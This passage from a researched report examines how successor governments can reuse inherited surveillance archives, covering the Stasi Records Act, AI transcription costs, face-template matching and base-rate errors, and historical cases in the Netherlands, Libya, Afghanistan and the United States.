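The Act also restricted the agency. Staff could open only the records they needed for their work and had to document each access and the reason for it. The agency could not set up any automated system for giving out information. Its own databases could contain only what it needed to find records and identify the people in them, which kept the agency from building a better index of East Germans than the Stasi had.

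The Act required every public body and private person holding Stasi records to report them, and private holders who did not risked a fine of up to 500,000 marks. People who had obtained records illegally could escape punishment by reporting them within three months. These rules were a sensible response to the trade in stolen files, though Germany could not enforce them on the copies in Moscow or Washington.

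### How many people asked

By the end of 2019 the archive had received more than 7.3 million requests. About 3.3 million came from people asking for personal files, and most of the rest came from employers and public bodies, many of them for vetting. Some people applied or were vetted more than once, so these figures don't show how many people were involved.

Legner estimates that the Stasi had files on only 40 to 50 percent of the people who asked to see theirs. By late 2002, about 540,000 people had read their files in the archive's reading rooms, and the archive had received nearly 300,000 requests for the real names behind code names.

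Annual requests fell from more than 400,000 in some years of the early 1990s to an average of about 41,000 since 2021. DPA International's *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025) reports that citizens still submitted 16,213 applications in the first half of 2025.

In the first decade, some people waited four or five years to see their files. FIM-Portal's *Akteneinsicht in Unterlagen des ehemaligen DDR-Staatssicherheitsdienstes*, an official guide to applying, still allows half a year for a first reply. Redaction causes much of the delay. Around 2003, nearly 700 officials handled citizens' requests, and they spent most of their time covering up other people's details.

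The archive hopes AI will shorten the search. It has scanned about 5.5 million cards from the Stasi's index of real names, and in a pilot its software read about half the cards without error. Staff will correct the others. The public will still not be able to search the files, because most have no closure period and archivists protect the people in them by doing the search themselves.

### Helmut Kohl's telephone calls

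The Act's drafters had not planned to give journalists access, but agreed to it after the press protested, led by Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*. Journalists and researchers could see files on informants and officers, with victims' details removed. The archive also gave them material on prominent people, and for years few of the East German politicians, artists and athletes it covered objected.

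That changed during a scandal over illegal funding of Kohl's party, the CDU. The archive released transcripts of tapped calls by leading CDU politicians and planned to release similar files on Kohl, who sued. Birthler argued that public figures deserved less protection than ordinary citizens. But the Act opened files on historical figures and office-holders "unless they are data subjects or third parties", and a politician whose phone the Stasi had tapped was plainly a data subject, the Act's term for someone spied on. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for Kohl in 2002.

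Many Social Democrats and Greens were furious that Kohl had won a protection that no prominent East German had received while he was chancellor. Their complaint about fairness was reasonable, but it could equally have supported protecting the East Germans too. A more practical objection was that the ruling closed off much of what historians wanted, since the Stasi learned about Western politicians largely by spying on them.

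The governing Social Democrats and Greens then changed the law so that the commissioner could release such files case by case. The current law lets the archive release information about a public figure's political or official role unless the person's interest in secrecy outweighs the reasons for release. In weighing the two, the archive must consider whether the Stasi obtained the information by violating human rights. That should make the record of a tapped call harder to get than a report on a public speech. The archive must also warn the person beforehand and consider any objections.

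The case also tested the commissioner's independence. Otto Schily, the interior minister, agreed with Kohl but did not ask the cabinet to overrule the commissioner, and the dispute went to court instead.

### Who should run the archive

The agency needed people who understood the files, and in 1991 almost all who did were former Stasi officers. It hired about a dozen. Most had worked only in the Stasi's archive, but a colonel and a lieutenant colonel came from the unit that evaluated information for Erich Mielke, the Stasi's chief. Critics objected to letting former officers near the files of the Stasi's victims. The agency's new staff did not know how the Stasi worked and had little time to learn, but that justified a short period of advice better than it justified permanent jobs. After a few years the agency used the two senior men only in exceptional cases. Parliament later added a section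 on employing former Stasi staff to the Act. The archive may also vet employees who handle the files, and this power has no end date.

In June 2021 the files moved to the Federal Archives. Parliament abolished the commissioner's agency and created a separate commissioner to speak for the dictatorship's victims. Opponents had feared that the move would restrict or even end the examination of East German injustice. But it only partly resembled West Germany's 1990 plan, because the special access rules stayed in force, as promised in a Bundestag paper on the move.

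The federal government's own review, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), calls those fears groundless and cites the stable number of requests. That number is good evidence that people can still get at their files, but weaker evidence about independence, which the review barely discusses. The Act no longer gives the files an elected custodian who is hard to dismiss, and the new victims' commissioner does not hold the files. The review also recommends letting the archive's advisory board lapse in 2027, while noting that the board will send the Bundestag's party groups its own account of the shortcomings it still sees. None of this has mattered much under governments that respect the Act.

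### What West Germany supplied

Another country could easily copy the Act's definitions, but it would have more trouble finding the courts and the money. If the archive refused a public authority's request, the authority could go to an administrative court. This gave ministers a lawful way to challenge the archivists and less reason to pressure them. The highest courts also made vetting more consistent, after employers had reached very different decisions on similar evidence. All of these courts had decades of experience, and none had belonged to the fallen regime.

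The archive was expensive from the start. The federal government's 1991 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Unterlagen des Staatssicherheitsdienstes*, allowed for 250 extra posts and about 18 million marks a year for research and documentation alone. The agency employed up to 3,400 people. Its 2002 budget was €103 million, more than twice that of the Federal Archives and about four-fifths that of the domestic intelligence agency.

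West Germany also had its own security services and civil servants, so the united country could manage without the Stasi's officers and replace people who failed vetting. One drawback was that most of the records agency's senior staff came from the West and knew little about life in East Germany. But having replacements available removed a common reason for leaving files with the people who made them. In Poland and Hungary, the old institutions kept running, and the records generally stayed with interior ministries for years.

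Romania tried something closer to the German model in 2000, when it set up a committee to give people access to their files. According to Danielson, the committee did not get the staff or offices it needed, and nobody told its members where all the files were.

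## What does AI change about an inherited surveillance archive?

The German records agency needed hundreds of officials to answer citizens' requests, and a government that wanted to misuse the same files would also have needed a large staff. Most pages in a paper archive do little harm because nobody has the time to read them.

AI removes much of that protection, since software can now read and search an archive at a price that even a poor government could afford. AI does much less to make the records accurate. A successor can therefore get many more answers from an archive without knowing which are right.

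### The price of reading everything

Germany's federal government counts about 1.4 billion file pages on the Stasi archive's shelves. An older Bundesarchiv fact sheet, *Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv kompakt*, gives 887 million sheets, and the two figures are consistent if many sheets have text on both sides. A clerk who took two minutes a page and worked 1,600 hours a year would need about 29,000 years to read every page once. The Stasi's 91,000 staff, working full-time, could have done it in about four months, but a new government with a thousand clerks would need about 29 years.

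A language model reads a scanned page as an image. AI companies measure and bill both text and images in tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts one token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels, up to 4,784 tokens for a high-resolution image. It also estimates that the text of a typical PDF page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. Many Stasi pages are forms or short typed reports, so the low end of that range seems reasonable.

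The estimate below therefore assumes 5,000 tokens going in for each page (the image and a short instruction) and 1,500 coming out (a full transcript). It also assumes that the model reads each page once, writes out no lengthy reasoning, and runs at the discounted rate for jobs that can wait. The total cost is then

1.4 billion × (5,000 × input price + 1,500 × output price),

with both prices per token. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from Google's price list, both as they stood in autumn 2026.

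| Model | Price per million tokens, in and out | Cost of 1,000 pages | Cost of the whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 and $0.25 | $0.63 | $0.9 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.15 and $1.25 | $2.63 | $3.7 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.375 and $1.875 | $4.69 | $6.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 and $20 | $50 | $70 million |

The Gemini figures are rougher because Google may count image tokens differently. A sensible government would also mix models. It could use the cheapest model to read every page, then send the most interesting 1 percent to the most expensive one. This would cost about $1.6 million in total, a small fraction of the archive's yearly budget.

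These figures leave out scanning, which costs far more. By the end of 2025 the archive had systematically scanned 11.5 million pages, or less than 1 percent, and at its current rate of about six million a year the rest would take more than 230 years. Michael Hollmann, as president of the Federal Archives, told the Bundestag that scanning about 15 kilometres of other federal files over ten years would cost between €6.5 million and €7.5 million a year. At that price per kilometre, the Stasi's 111 kilometres would cost roughly €480 million to €555 million, or more than 500 times the cheapest estimate for reading them. (The two jobs differ, so only the rough size of the gap means much.)

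The Stasi's files still have some protection because they are on paper. A secret police that works on computers leaves files that need no scanning, so its successor can start reading them on the first day. If foreign AI companies refused the work, the successor could run a downloadable model on its own machines, though the cost would be different.

### New questions for old material

The Stasi arranged its files so that officers could look up a named person. According to the Bundesarchiv, staff can search 97.6 percent of the shelved records by person, but only about 45 of the 112 kilometres by subject. An officer could easily find the Stasi's records on Renate, the teacher in Halle, but would have had to read files more or less at random to find everyone in Halle who had complained about food shortages in 1984.

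Once a model has transcribed the pages, both questions take about the same effort to answer. This matters most for people who appear only in someone else's file. A text search for "drinking" would find Frau Albrecht, Renate's neighbour, even if the Stasi never made an index card for her.

AI makes an even bigger difference to sound recordings, because until recently somebody had to listen to them. The archive has digitised about 20,300 Stasi recordings, which total two million minutes and would take one person about 21 years to hear, listening full time. Google charges around half a cent a minute for transcription that also separates the speakers, so transcribing the whole collection would cost about $10,000. Transcripts of muffled voices on old tape will contain many mistakes, but most of these won't matter to a searcher who only wants to know which recordings to play.

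The same applies to people on video. Moscow has used face recognition against people after they protested. The city introduced its Sfera system as a way to pay for metro rides and connected it to passport and local administration databases. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier protests also reported that police arrested them before large public holidays, when no new protest had begun.

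These reports don't establish that the police searched old footage, since live cameras may have recognised people the police had already listed as protesters. In both cases, though, joining one protest exposed people to arrest later.

Retrospective search also depends on stored records, and some police forces delete their footage within weeks. But a system can delete the video and keep the face templates. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes. If cameras capture each of 10 million people 20 times a day, a year of sightings comes to 73 billion templates, or about 150 terabytes, which would fit on a shelf of hard drives. A government could obey a strict rule on deleting video and still look up every camera that Dorota had walked past that year.

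### What a face template can do years later

Developers use many photographs of many people to train the neural network that computes a template. They adjust it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. It can then compute a useful template for someone who was not in the training photographs.

Many systems scale each template so that, treated as an arrow in 512-dimensional space, it has length 1. They can then compare two templates, a and b, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

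similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

This is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 for identical templates and is usually close to 0 for those of unrelated people. It takes so little computation that an ordinary server can compare one face with 10 million others in a few seconds.

How far to trust a face match depends on what the searcher asked, because some questions require many more comparisons than others. Suppose that, at the operator's threshold, the system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A successor checking whether Dorota attended a demonstration would compare her template with, say, 5,000 faces in the crowd and should expect 0.005 false matches. To identify everyone in that crowd, the successor would have to compare each face with 10 million identity photographs and should expect about ten false matches per face, or 50,000 in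 total.

The right person will usually still score highest if the picture is clear. But a foreign visitor has no identity photograph in the database, so every candidate the system returns will be wrong. An inherited system is therefore better at checking up on people the new rulers already suspect than at identifying strangers.

Biometric templates age slowly because fingerprints and irises change little during adult life. Faces change more, and similarity scores fall as the time between two photographs grows, but a government can refresh its records whenever people renew their identity cards. A successor regime may also inherit a very large collection. India's biometric identity system, for example, has over a billion users (Ford, 2020, *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*).

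The conversion that Rubab, Tong and Ross tested suggests that changing vendors is weak protection, even though it should in theory make the old templates useless. The conversion probably works because all the networks are trained for the same task, so they largely treat the same faces as similar and differ mainly in how they orient the space. Rotation preserves the angles between templates, so a single rotation can align most of the old templates with the new system.

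A successor regime that still has the original photographs can make new templates from them, so converting the old templates matters only when most of the photographs are gone. Encrypting the old templates would prevent conversion, unless the old regime left the key behind.

Someone who has the templates but not the photographs can also try to rebuild the faces, as Shen and colleagues did. A common approach is to train a second network to draw a face whose template is close to the stored one. This usually requires the original recognition software, or at least a way to get templates from it for many practice photographs. The picture may have the wrong hair or skin texture, but if it resembles Dorota closely enough, any other vendor's system can use it to compute a new template for her.

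### A flag without its error rate

A page in a paper file usually shows who reported something and what they claimed to have seen. Stasi files contain plenty of errors, but they give a reader claims to check, which a risk score often doesn't. In Xinjiang, according to Sania and colleagues, officials could record that someone had donated to a mosque, and the indicators of criminality included changes in facial expression and skin pores. The Israeli military's Lavender system was more likely to pick out people in Gaza as targets if they changed phones or addresses every few months, as people often do in a war. A successor who inherited only the resulting lists would see the names of supposedly dangerous people, but no record of phone changes or mosque donations.

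The list may also be mostly wrong, even if the program that made it was good. Suppose a new government inherits software that identifies secret police informants from phone records. It runs the software on 10 million people, of whom 1 percent were informants, close to the share in East Germany. The software flags 95 percent of the informants (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

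| | Informants | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 495,000 | 590,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,410,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

The software flags 590,000 people, but only 95,000 of them, or about 16 percent, were informants. Innocent people outnumber informants by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as 95 percent accurate, although a program that declared everybody innocent would be 99 percent accurate.

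The specificity would have to rise to about 99 percent for half the flags to be right. A second test that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would cut the 590,000 suspects to 115,000, of whom 78 percent would be informants. But another program that uses the same phone records will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a witness or a signed agreement to inform is a much better second test.

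The same software would do well on a narrower group. Among 10,000 former officials, of whom 2,000 had been informants, it would flag 2,300 people and be correct for 83 percent of them. It is also quite good at clearing people, since only about one in 1,900 of those it leaves unflagged in the full population was an informant. An investigator could reasonably use the flags to decide which files to read first, but dismissing all 590,000 people flagged in the full population on that basis would be indefensible.

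This arithmetic is possible only if somebody has kept the error rates and recorded what they mean. Sania and colleagues report an "identification error margin" of 10 percent for Lavender. An outsider who inherited only that figure might think one flag in ten was wrong, or that the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten. In the informant example, the first reading would mean that 59,000 of the 590,000 flags were false, and the second that 990,000 people were wrongly flagged.

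Amsterdam did better with SlimmeCheck, a program for spotting welfare fraud. In testing, its developers found it more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship and those with non-Western nationalities. The city later shut it down, citing evidence that it performed worse than the existing process. Anyone who finds an old SlimmeCheck score can therefore find out how little to rely on it.

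### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, including SlimmeCheck and Lavender, to learn which features make authoritarian practices easier. They expected the answer to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies.

| System | Where | Use | Public evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Reports that many national police databases are out of date or wrong |
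| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for wanted people in crowds | Pilot results and outside evaluations |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Pilot results, outside evaluation and bias tests |
| Lavender | Gaza Strip | Recommended people as military targets | A reported 10 percent error margin |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Combines police and other data to flag people | No published pilot results |
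| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments and identifies people by face | Pilot results, with little detail on the method |

The researchers chose systems that credibly used AI, operated under different kinds of government and had enough public documentation in English. They traced each system through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase and testing to its current state. Their evidence included procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and interviews, most of it examined in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people in advance.

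Both democracies and autocracies had systems that pooled data from many agencies, operated in legal gaps or relied on safeguards that users could ignore. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence work. Britain regulates police face recognition through a patchwork of recommendations, which leaves operators wide discretion. The Israeli military said that analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law, but investigative reports described analysts who spent 20 seconds confirming only that a target was male.

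By the time of the study, SlimmeCheck was the only system confirmed to have been shut down. Lavender was reportedly no longer in use, and the other four systems were still expanding.

This suggests that an authoritarian successor to a democracy might have less to build than one would hope. That is an inference, because the study did not follow any of the systems through a change of regime. It also looked only for features that make abuse easier and left those that prevent it for later research. This is a serious gap, since Amsterdam's tests and its willingness to act on them were a safeguard of the kind it left out. Finding dangerous features in a democracy's system does not show that the system is as dangerous there as it would be in an autocracy. Sania and colleagues also warn against generalising from six systems that differ so much in scale, purpose and available evidence.

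### Copies outside the archive

Public bodies built two of the six systems, SlimmeCheck and Lavender, on their own. The other four came from private vendors or from partnerships with them, so a handover will often involve companies whose ownership does not change with the regime.

Flock Safety is the most extreme case. It has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and private owners hold much of the footage. Sania and colleagues describe how private citizens informally share number-plate data with the police, and how this helps federal agencies get around state laws. If a reforming government locked the police database, the private copies would remain, and a hostile government that found the database empty could ask the owners for them.

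Partner agencies also keep copies, as they did when records were on paper. WordDisk's *Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that the CIA passed some of its Rosenholz material to Britain, and that in 2011 the security service MI5 refused a German request to return it because it might expose British people who had spied for the Stasi. The entry is thin evidence of MI5's motives, but the refusal would be unsurprising, since an agency that hands over its copy loses control over who reads it.

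AI mainly makes copying more routine. Somebody had to decide to microfilm the Stasi's foreign intelligence index, whereas cloud systems make backups automatically. Using AI to read an archive can create another copy. According to Google's price list, the company uses material from its free service, but not its paid one, to improve its products. An official who pasted a few files into the free version to save money would be giving Google copies it could use for that purpose.

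Having the data still doesn't guarantee being able to use them. The custodian of the Stasi's tapes struggled with them for eight years. An outside copy can also help the people it describes, because it may survive when the old regime burns its own. The CIA's copy of the Stasi's index cards survived in this way.

### Reading the Stasi's cards for its victims

Victims and courts can also benefit when AI makes an archive faster to search. Between 1991 and 2020, the Stasi archive received about 517,000 requests connected with rehabilitation, compensation or prosecution, according to the Bundesarchiv's fact sheet. The German government expects a marked rise in requests in 2026 because parliament has amended the compensation laws. Many applicants are old, so faster searches could help more of them get an answer while they are still alive.

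Most searches for a person begin with F 16, the index of real names. Staff handled about 364,500 such searches in the two years to June 2025, so the Bundesarchiv is training neural networks to read the cards. One model finds the text on the scanned card, another reads it, and a third identifies the surname, the date of birth and the registration number that leads to the case file.

The project first tested existing software. Staff then prepared examples from the three most common card forms in each index, and the contractor used them to adapt the models. A third round of work clearly improved the reading of surnames, first names, and dates and places of birth. The Bundesarchiv does not report the same improvement for registration numbers, which matter most for finding the right file.

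The Stasi also used many different forms, and a model that reads one layout well may put text in the wrong field on another. The archive has prepared test sets for 30 forms to find out how serious this problem is. F 16 and F 22 are only two of about 11,200 card indexes, which together contain 47.8 million cards.

Handwriting is harder still. Politik & Kultur's *Ohne Menschen können die Maschinen nicht lernen* describes the Federal Archives' first attempt to read it with AI, on files from the former German colonial office that are full of marginal notes in several hands. Neural networks read such pages considerably better than earlier methods. They can also help people who never learned the old German script, which now includes most potential readers of the files.

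The card project has moved slowly, and the archive was still preparing a tender in mid-2025. A contract notice from the Beschaffungsamt des BMI, *Software für Texterkennung*, shows that in March 2026 the government bought text-recognition software for the Federal Archives from the German company Bechtle, for up to 20 million images over three years. The notice does not mention the Stasi, but the timing and size of the contract would suit the card indexes. Bidders had to agree in writing to keep personal data confidential.

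Software that misreads registration numbers could make some victims look like informants. About 8.2 million F 16 cards survive from Berlin and the regions, and if the software misread the number on 1 percent of them, about 82,000 cards would lead to the wrong file or to none. An archivist who opened the file would normally notice the mistake, but a government that ran the whole index through a program and acted on the output would not.

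The Bundesarchiv also hopes to scan F 22, the index of cases, which the Stasi kept apart from F 16 to hide its informants. Once software has read both, a single database query can match their entries by registration number and produce a draft list of informants. The archive could then tell Renate much sooner who "Linde" was. An intelligence service that obtained the database could find thousands of former informants to recruit or blackmail.

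## How have new rulers reused surveillance data and equipment?

Germany passed a law to stop officials from using the Stasi's files against the people in them. Other new rulers had no such law or interpreted theirs broadly. Nazi occupiers used the Dutch population register to find Jews, and Libya's revolutionaries reportedly turned Gaddafi's interception equipment back on. The Taliban took over buildings that held data about their enemies, though it is unclear how much of it they could read. In the United States, where power changed hands through an election, immigration officers got tens of thousands of addresses from the tax agency before courts intervened.

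People gave much of this information to get an identity card, a salary or medical care, and it became a surveillance record only when a later government used it to look for them.

### The Netherlands under German occupation

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a population register covering almost everyone in the country. H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, promised in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave" (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*). He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social researchers. Methorst and his colleague J. L. Lentz had already explained the system in a German statistics journal, in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936).

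Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 and set up a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong. Dutch officials stayed in their jobs. Lentz, who by then ran the population registration office, quickly adapted the population register to create special registers of Jews and Roma.

Amsterdam's officials could count residents of the Jewish faith, and the city's statistics office drew a map of where they lived, which the educational website Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces. But the Nazi occupiers defined Jews by descent, which the Dutch had not recorded. In January 1941 the head of the German administration, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register by late February. Hardly anyone refused, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). In total, 160,820 people registered,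 of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews because they had three or four Jewish grandparents.

Clerks copied each person's answers onto that person's card in the population register and sent the form to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate used the forms to make two copies of a separate card index of Jews, with the help of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had set up to pass on their orders. One copy went to the German agency that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork. Trains from Westerbork to the death camps began running in mid-July 1942.

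The index took months to make, partly because 80,000 Jews lived in Amsterdam. The German security police did not want to wait, so they ordered town halls, province by province, to hand over lists of Jewish residents. In 1942 they ordered new lists. Mayors also had to report changes in the status of anyone listed.

On 27 March 1943 a resistance group tried to destroy the population registry in Amsterdam. Its members entered dressed as policemen, drugged the guards and carried them outside, then set off explosives among the cards. Sympathetic firemen responded slowly, then soaked the building with water. By the usual estimate, fire and water ruined about 15 percent of the cards. The Germans caught most of the group and executed twelve men, including one of its leaders, the artist and writer Willem Arondeus.

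The group wanted to stop officials from checking forged identity cards against the originals. The attack came too late for most Jews, because the deportations had been under way for eight months and the Germans had their own index of Jews. It probably helped people hiding on false papers more, but they remained at risk from the central records in The Hague, which British aircraft bombed in April 1944.

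Historians agree that the register helped the Germans but disagree about how much. In the Netherlands, 27 percent of Jews survived, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France. The historian Johan Blom attaches great importance to the efficient Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards. The Belgians and the French had a longer habit of evading their governments, so their registers were worse.

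Seltzer and Anderson also point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering. The comparison would be strong evidence because both groups lived under the same occupiers, but the explanation is hard to reconcile with Croes's finding that hardly anyone refused to register. The British historian Bob Moore has an explanation that doesn't depend on the register. German Jews knew what to expect from the Nazis and acted sooner, and some held posts in the Jewish Council and at Westerbork that let them delay the deportation of other German Jews.

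Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes tested the explanations by working out survival rates town by town. Many town halls had kept copies of the lists they gave the German police, so the researchers could match the names with a memorial book of the dead. About 12 percent of the listed Jews survived in Winschoten, 25 percent in Amsterdam, 52 percent in Enschede and 64 percent in Tilburg.

All of these towns belonged to the same national registration system, so it can't easily explain why a Jew in Tilburg was five times as likely to survive as one in Winschoten. Croes points instead to the German security police, who were better at finding hidden Jews in some districts than in others. But good records could still have lowered the survival rate by the same amount everywhere, and a comparison of Dutch towns would not reveal that.

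Comparing countries might reveal it, but they differed in too many other ways. The military administrations in Belgium and France were less single-minded about deportation. The Dutch resistance became organised only around May 1943, when most of the Jews who would die were already dead. About 25,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands and about the same number in Belgium, which was 18 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands and 38 percent of those in Belgium. De Haan, in *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*, argues that historians have looked too hard for peculiarly Dutch causes and neglected international ones such as German imperialism.

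The register probably made it quicker to find Jews and riskier to use false papers. Nobody has shown how many more people would have survived if the Dutch had kept less detailed records.

### Libya after Gaddafi

Muammar Gaddafi's government read its citizens' email and listened to their phone calls. In 2007 the French company Amesys sold it an internet surveillance system called Eagle. The company says Eagle analysed traffic on a few thousand internet lines and could not tap phones or read encrypted services such as Skype.

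The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Was Gaddafi 'cyber spying' on opponents in the UK?* describes a draft of the manual from March 2009. A screenshot in it lists about 40 email addresses and phone numbers, many of them used by exiled dissidents. Someone had blacked out the names so poorly that journalists could recover them. The first entry belonged to Mahmud Nacua, a writer in London who later became the new Libyan government's ambassador there.

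Also in 2009, Gaddafi's foreign intelligence chief summoned another writer on the list, Younis Fannush, and showed him printouts of his emails. The chief was courteous, but Fannush took the meeting as a warning and stopped writing for dissident websites. The Bureau found no clear evidence that the printouts came from Eagle.

Soon after rebels took Tripoli in August 2011, the Wall Street Journal found an abandoned monitoring room that still held Amesys manuals and surveillance files, according to Fox News' *Foreign Firms Helped Qaddafi Spy on Libyans*.

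The new rulers also gained control of the networks. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), one state company owned both mobile phone operators and the internet provider that controlled Libya's link to the outside world. Rebel engineers had taken over phone masts in the east during the war and run them as an independent network. Gaddafi's laws against critical speech were still in force in May 2012, although the transitional government had drafted a charter guaranteeing freedom of communication.

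In July 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that Libya's transitional government had restarted some of Gaddafi's interception equipment in autumn 2011 to track his loyalists. Officials had seen dozens of transcripts of phone calls and internet chats, including a call between Gaddafi's exiled son Saadi and a supporter inside Libya. The Register's *Libya's new rulers fire up Gaddafi's surveillance tech* gives a fairly full account.

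The new security service had a broad idea of who was a loyalist. The commander of its Tripoli branch said that the people he considered threats included businessmen who had grown rich under Gaddafi and schoolteachers who did not let children sing the new national anthem. Libyan activists objected that no court or law limited the surveillance.

The evidence that Libya's new rulers restarted Gaddafi-era surveillance is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. The original report relied on three unnamed officials, and later items such as OpenNet Initiative's *Gadhafi-Era Spy Tactics Quietly Restarted in Libya* (2012) repeat it without adding new sources. The deputy intelligence chief denied it, saying, "We don't have the staff or know-how to do this." But Barak Barfi, a researcher who had spent months with members of the transitional government, told the Associated Press (2012)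 that the services were still spying on phone calls and computer traffic with Gaddafi-era equipment. He may have heard this from some of the same people, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

If Amesys described Eagle accurately, the phone transcripts must have come from another system, which is plausible because Gaddafi had also bought equipment from China and South Africa. The reports all concern new interceptions. None describes the new services searching the emails and calls that Gaddafi's agents had stored, even though Libyan telecoms staff told Global Voices (2011) that the old government had collected massive quantities of both. Libya is therefore a case of reused equipment, but nobody has shown that the old records were reused too.

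### Afghanistan after August 2021

In Afghanistan, the main worry is the records. From 2004 the US military collected photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from Afghans who might pose a threat and from those who wanted to work on its bases. Under one of its guides, troops were to enrol everyone living in their area. The Afghan government collected the same kinds of data for identity cards and to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police. By 2021 these systems recorded who had served the state or worked with the Americans.

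The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, after a rapid advance that left officials little time to deal with their computers. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems, mostly through interviews with Afghan judges and others familiar with the systems.

| System | People in it | Evidence of Taliban access by March 2022 |
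|---|---|---|
| Electronic identity cards | Applicants, with their religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession | No confirmed searches |
| US military biometric system | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Captured scanners that held some of the profiles |
| Afghan government biometric system | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Soldiers and police, with their relatives and referees | Disputed |
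| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families, with addresses and car details | Judges were convinced of it but could not prove it |
| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence officers | An unnamed former official said the Taliban had seized equipment |

Taliban fighters tried to use biometrics to identify former members of the military. One former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld scanner he recognised from his own training. They told him they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military. The scanner found no match, and they let him go.

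His case shows that the Taliban had a working scanner and intended to use it to identify soldiers. But a search of the full army database should probably have found a commander, so the men who held him may have had only the data on the device. US personnel said each scanner could store at least several thousand profiles, which is well under 1 percent of the American collection. Those profiles included local people who had worked for US projects, so a single scanner could still be very dangerous in one district.

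The judges gave stronger hints that the Taliban were reading a central database. On the night they took one judge's city, fighters went to her home, found her gone and then went to her mother's house. The judge said that only the Supreme Court system contained her mother's address. Other judges relayed a report that passport officials in Bamiyan had identified a colleague as a judge from his fingerprints, and that the Taliban had then arrested him.

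None of this evidence is conclusive. Neighbours or former colleagues could have given the Taliban the mother's address, and the Bamiyan story came from a messaging group. A Taliban commander said in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to access national databases and look for journalists and human rights workers. This is a sort of admission, but he also had an interest in frightening people.

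The payroll for soldiers and police is the most disputed case. One UN employee said the Taliban now had "unfettered access to every government system". But technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of the contractor told a former government adviser that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. Their account seems more credible because they were closer to the system than the UN employee, but neither the US government nor the contractor has given a substantive answer.

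Human Rights Watch documented the killing or forced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule, but it didn't establish that those responsible used a database to find any of them. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* likewise distinguished attempted searches from proven access to the data.

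The Taliban needed help with some of the technology. A US special forces veteran thought they might need extra resources to get into the captured scanners but could perhaps get those from Pakistan, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan*. The Taliban also pressed people who had stayed. They ordered a court administrator to hand over his password for the criminal case system, and they detained two senior employees of a company that refused to keep maintaining another system.

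Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by hiding their occupations. Five of the six judges interviewed had not given their profession when they applied for the electronic identity card, and an army officer had said he was a farmer. But they couldn't change their fingerprints, and their employers' payroll systems still listed their real jobs.

### The United States after an election

Donald Trump's administration took office in January 2025 through an election, not the fall of a regime, and inherited working agencies along with information that people had given to earlier governments in return for services. It then sought some of that information for its campaign to deport immigrants.

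The largest dispute is over tax records. Immigrants in the country illegally still owe tax, and those who file returns give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their current address. The law makes tax information confidential, with some exceptions. In April 2025 the government signed an agreement letting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) request addresses from the IRS for criminal investigations. Several IRS officials quit over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

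ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned 47,289 addresses, less than 4 percent of those requested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), in 90 percent of the successful matches the IRS sent the address after finding that the name and taxpayer number from ICE matched its own records.

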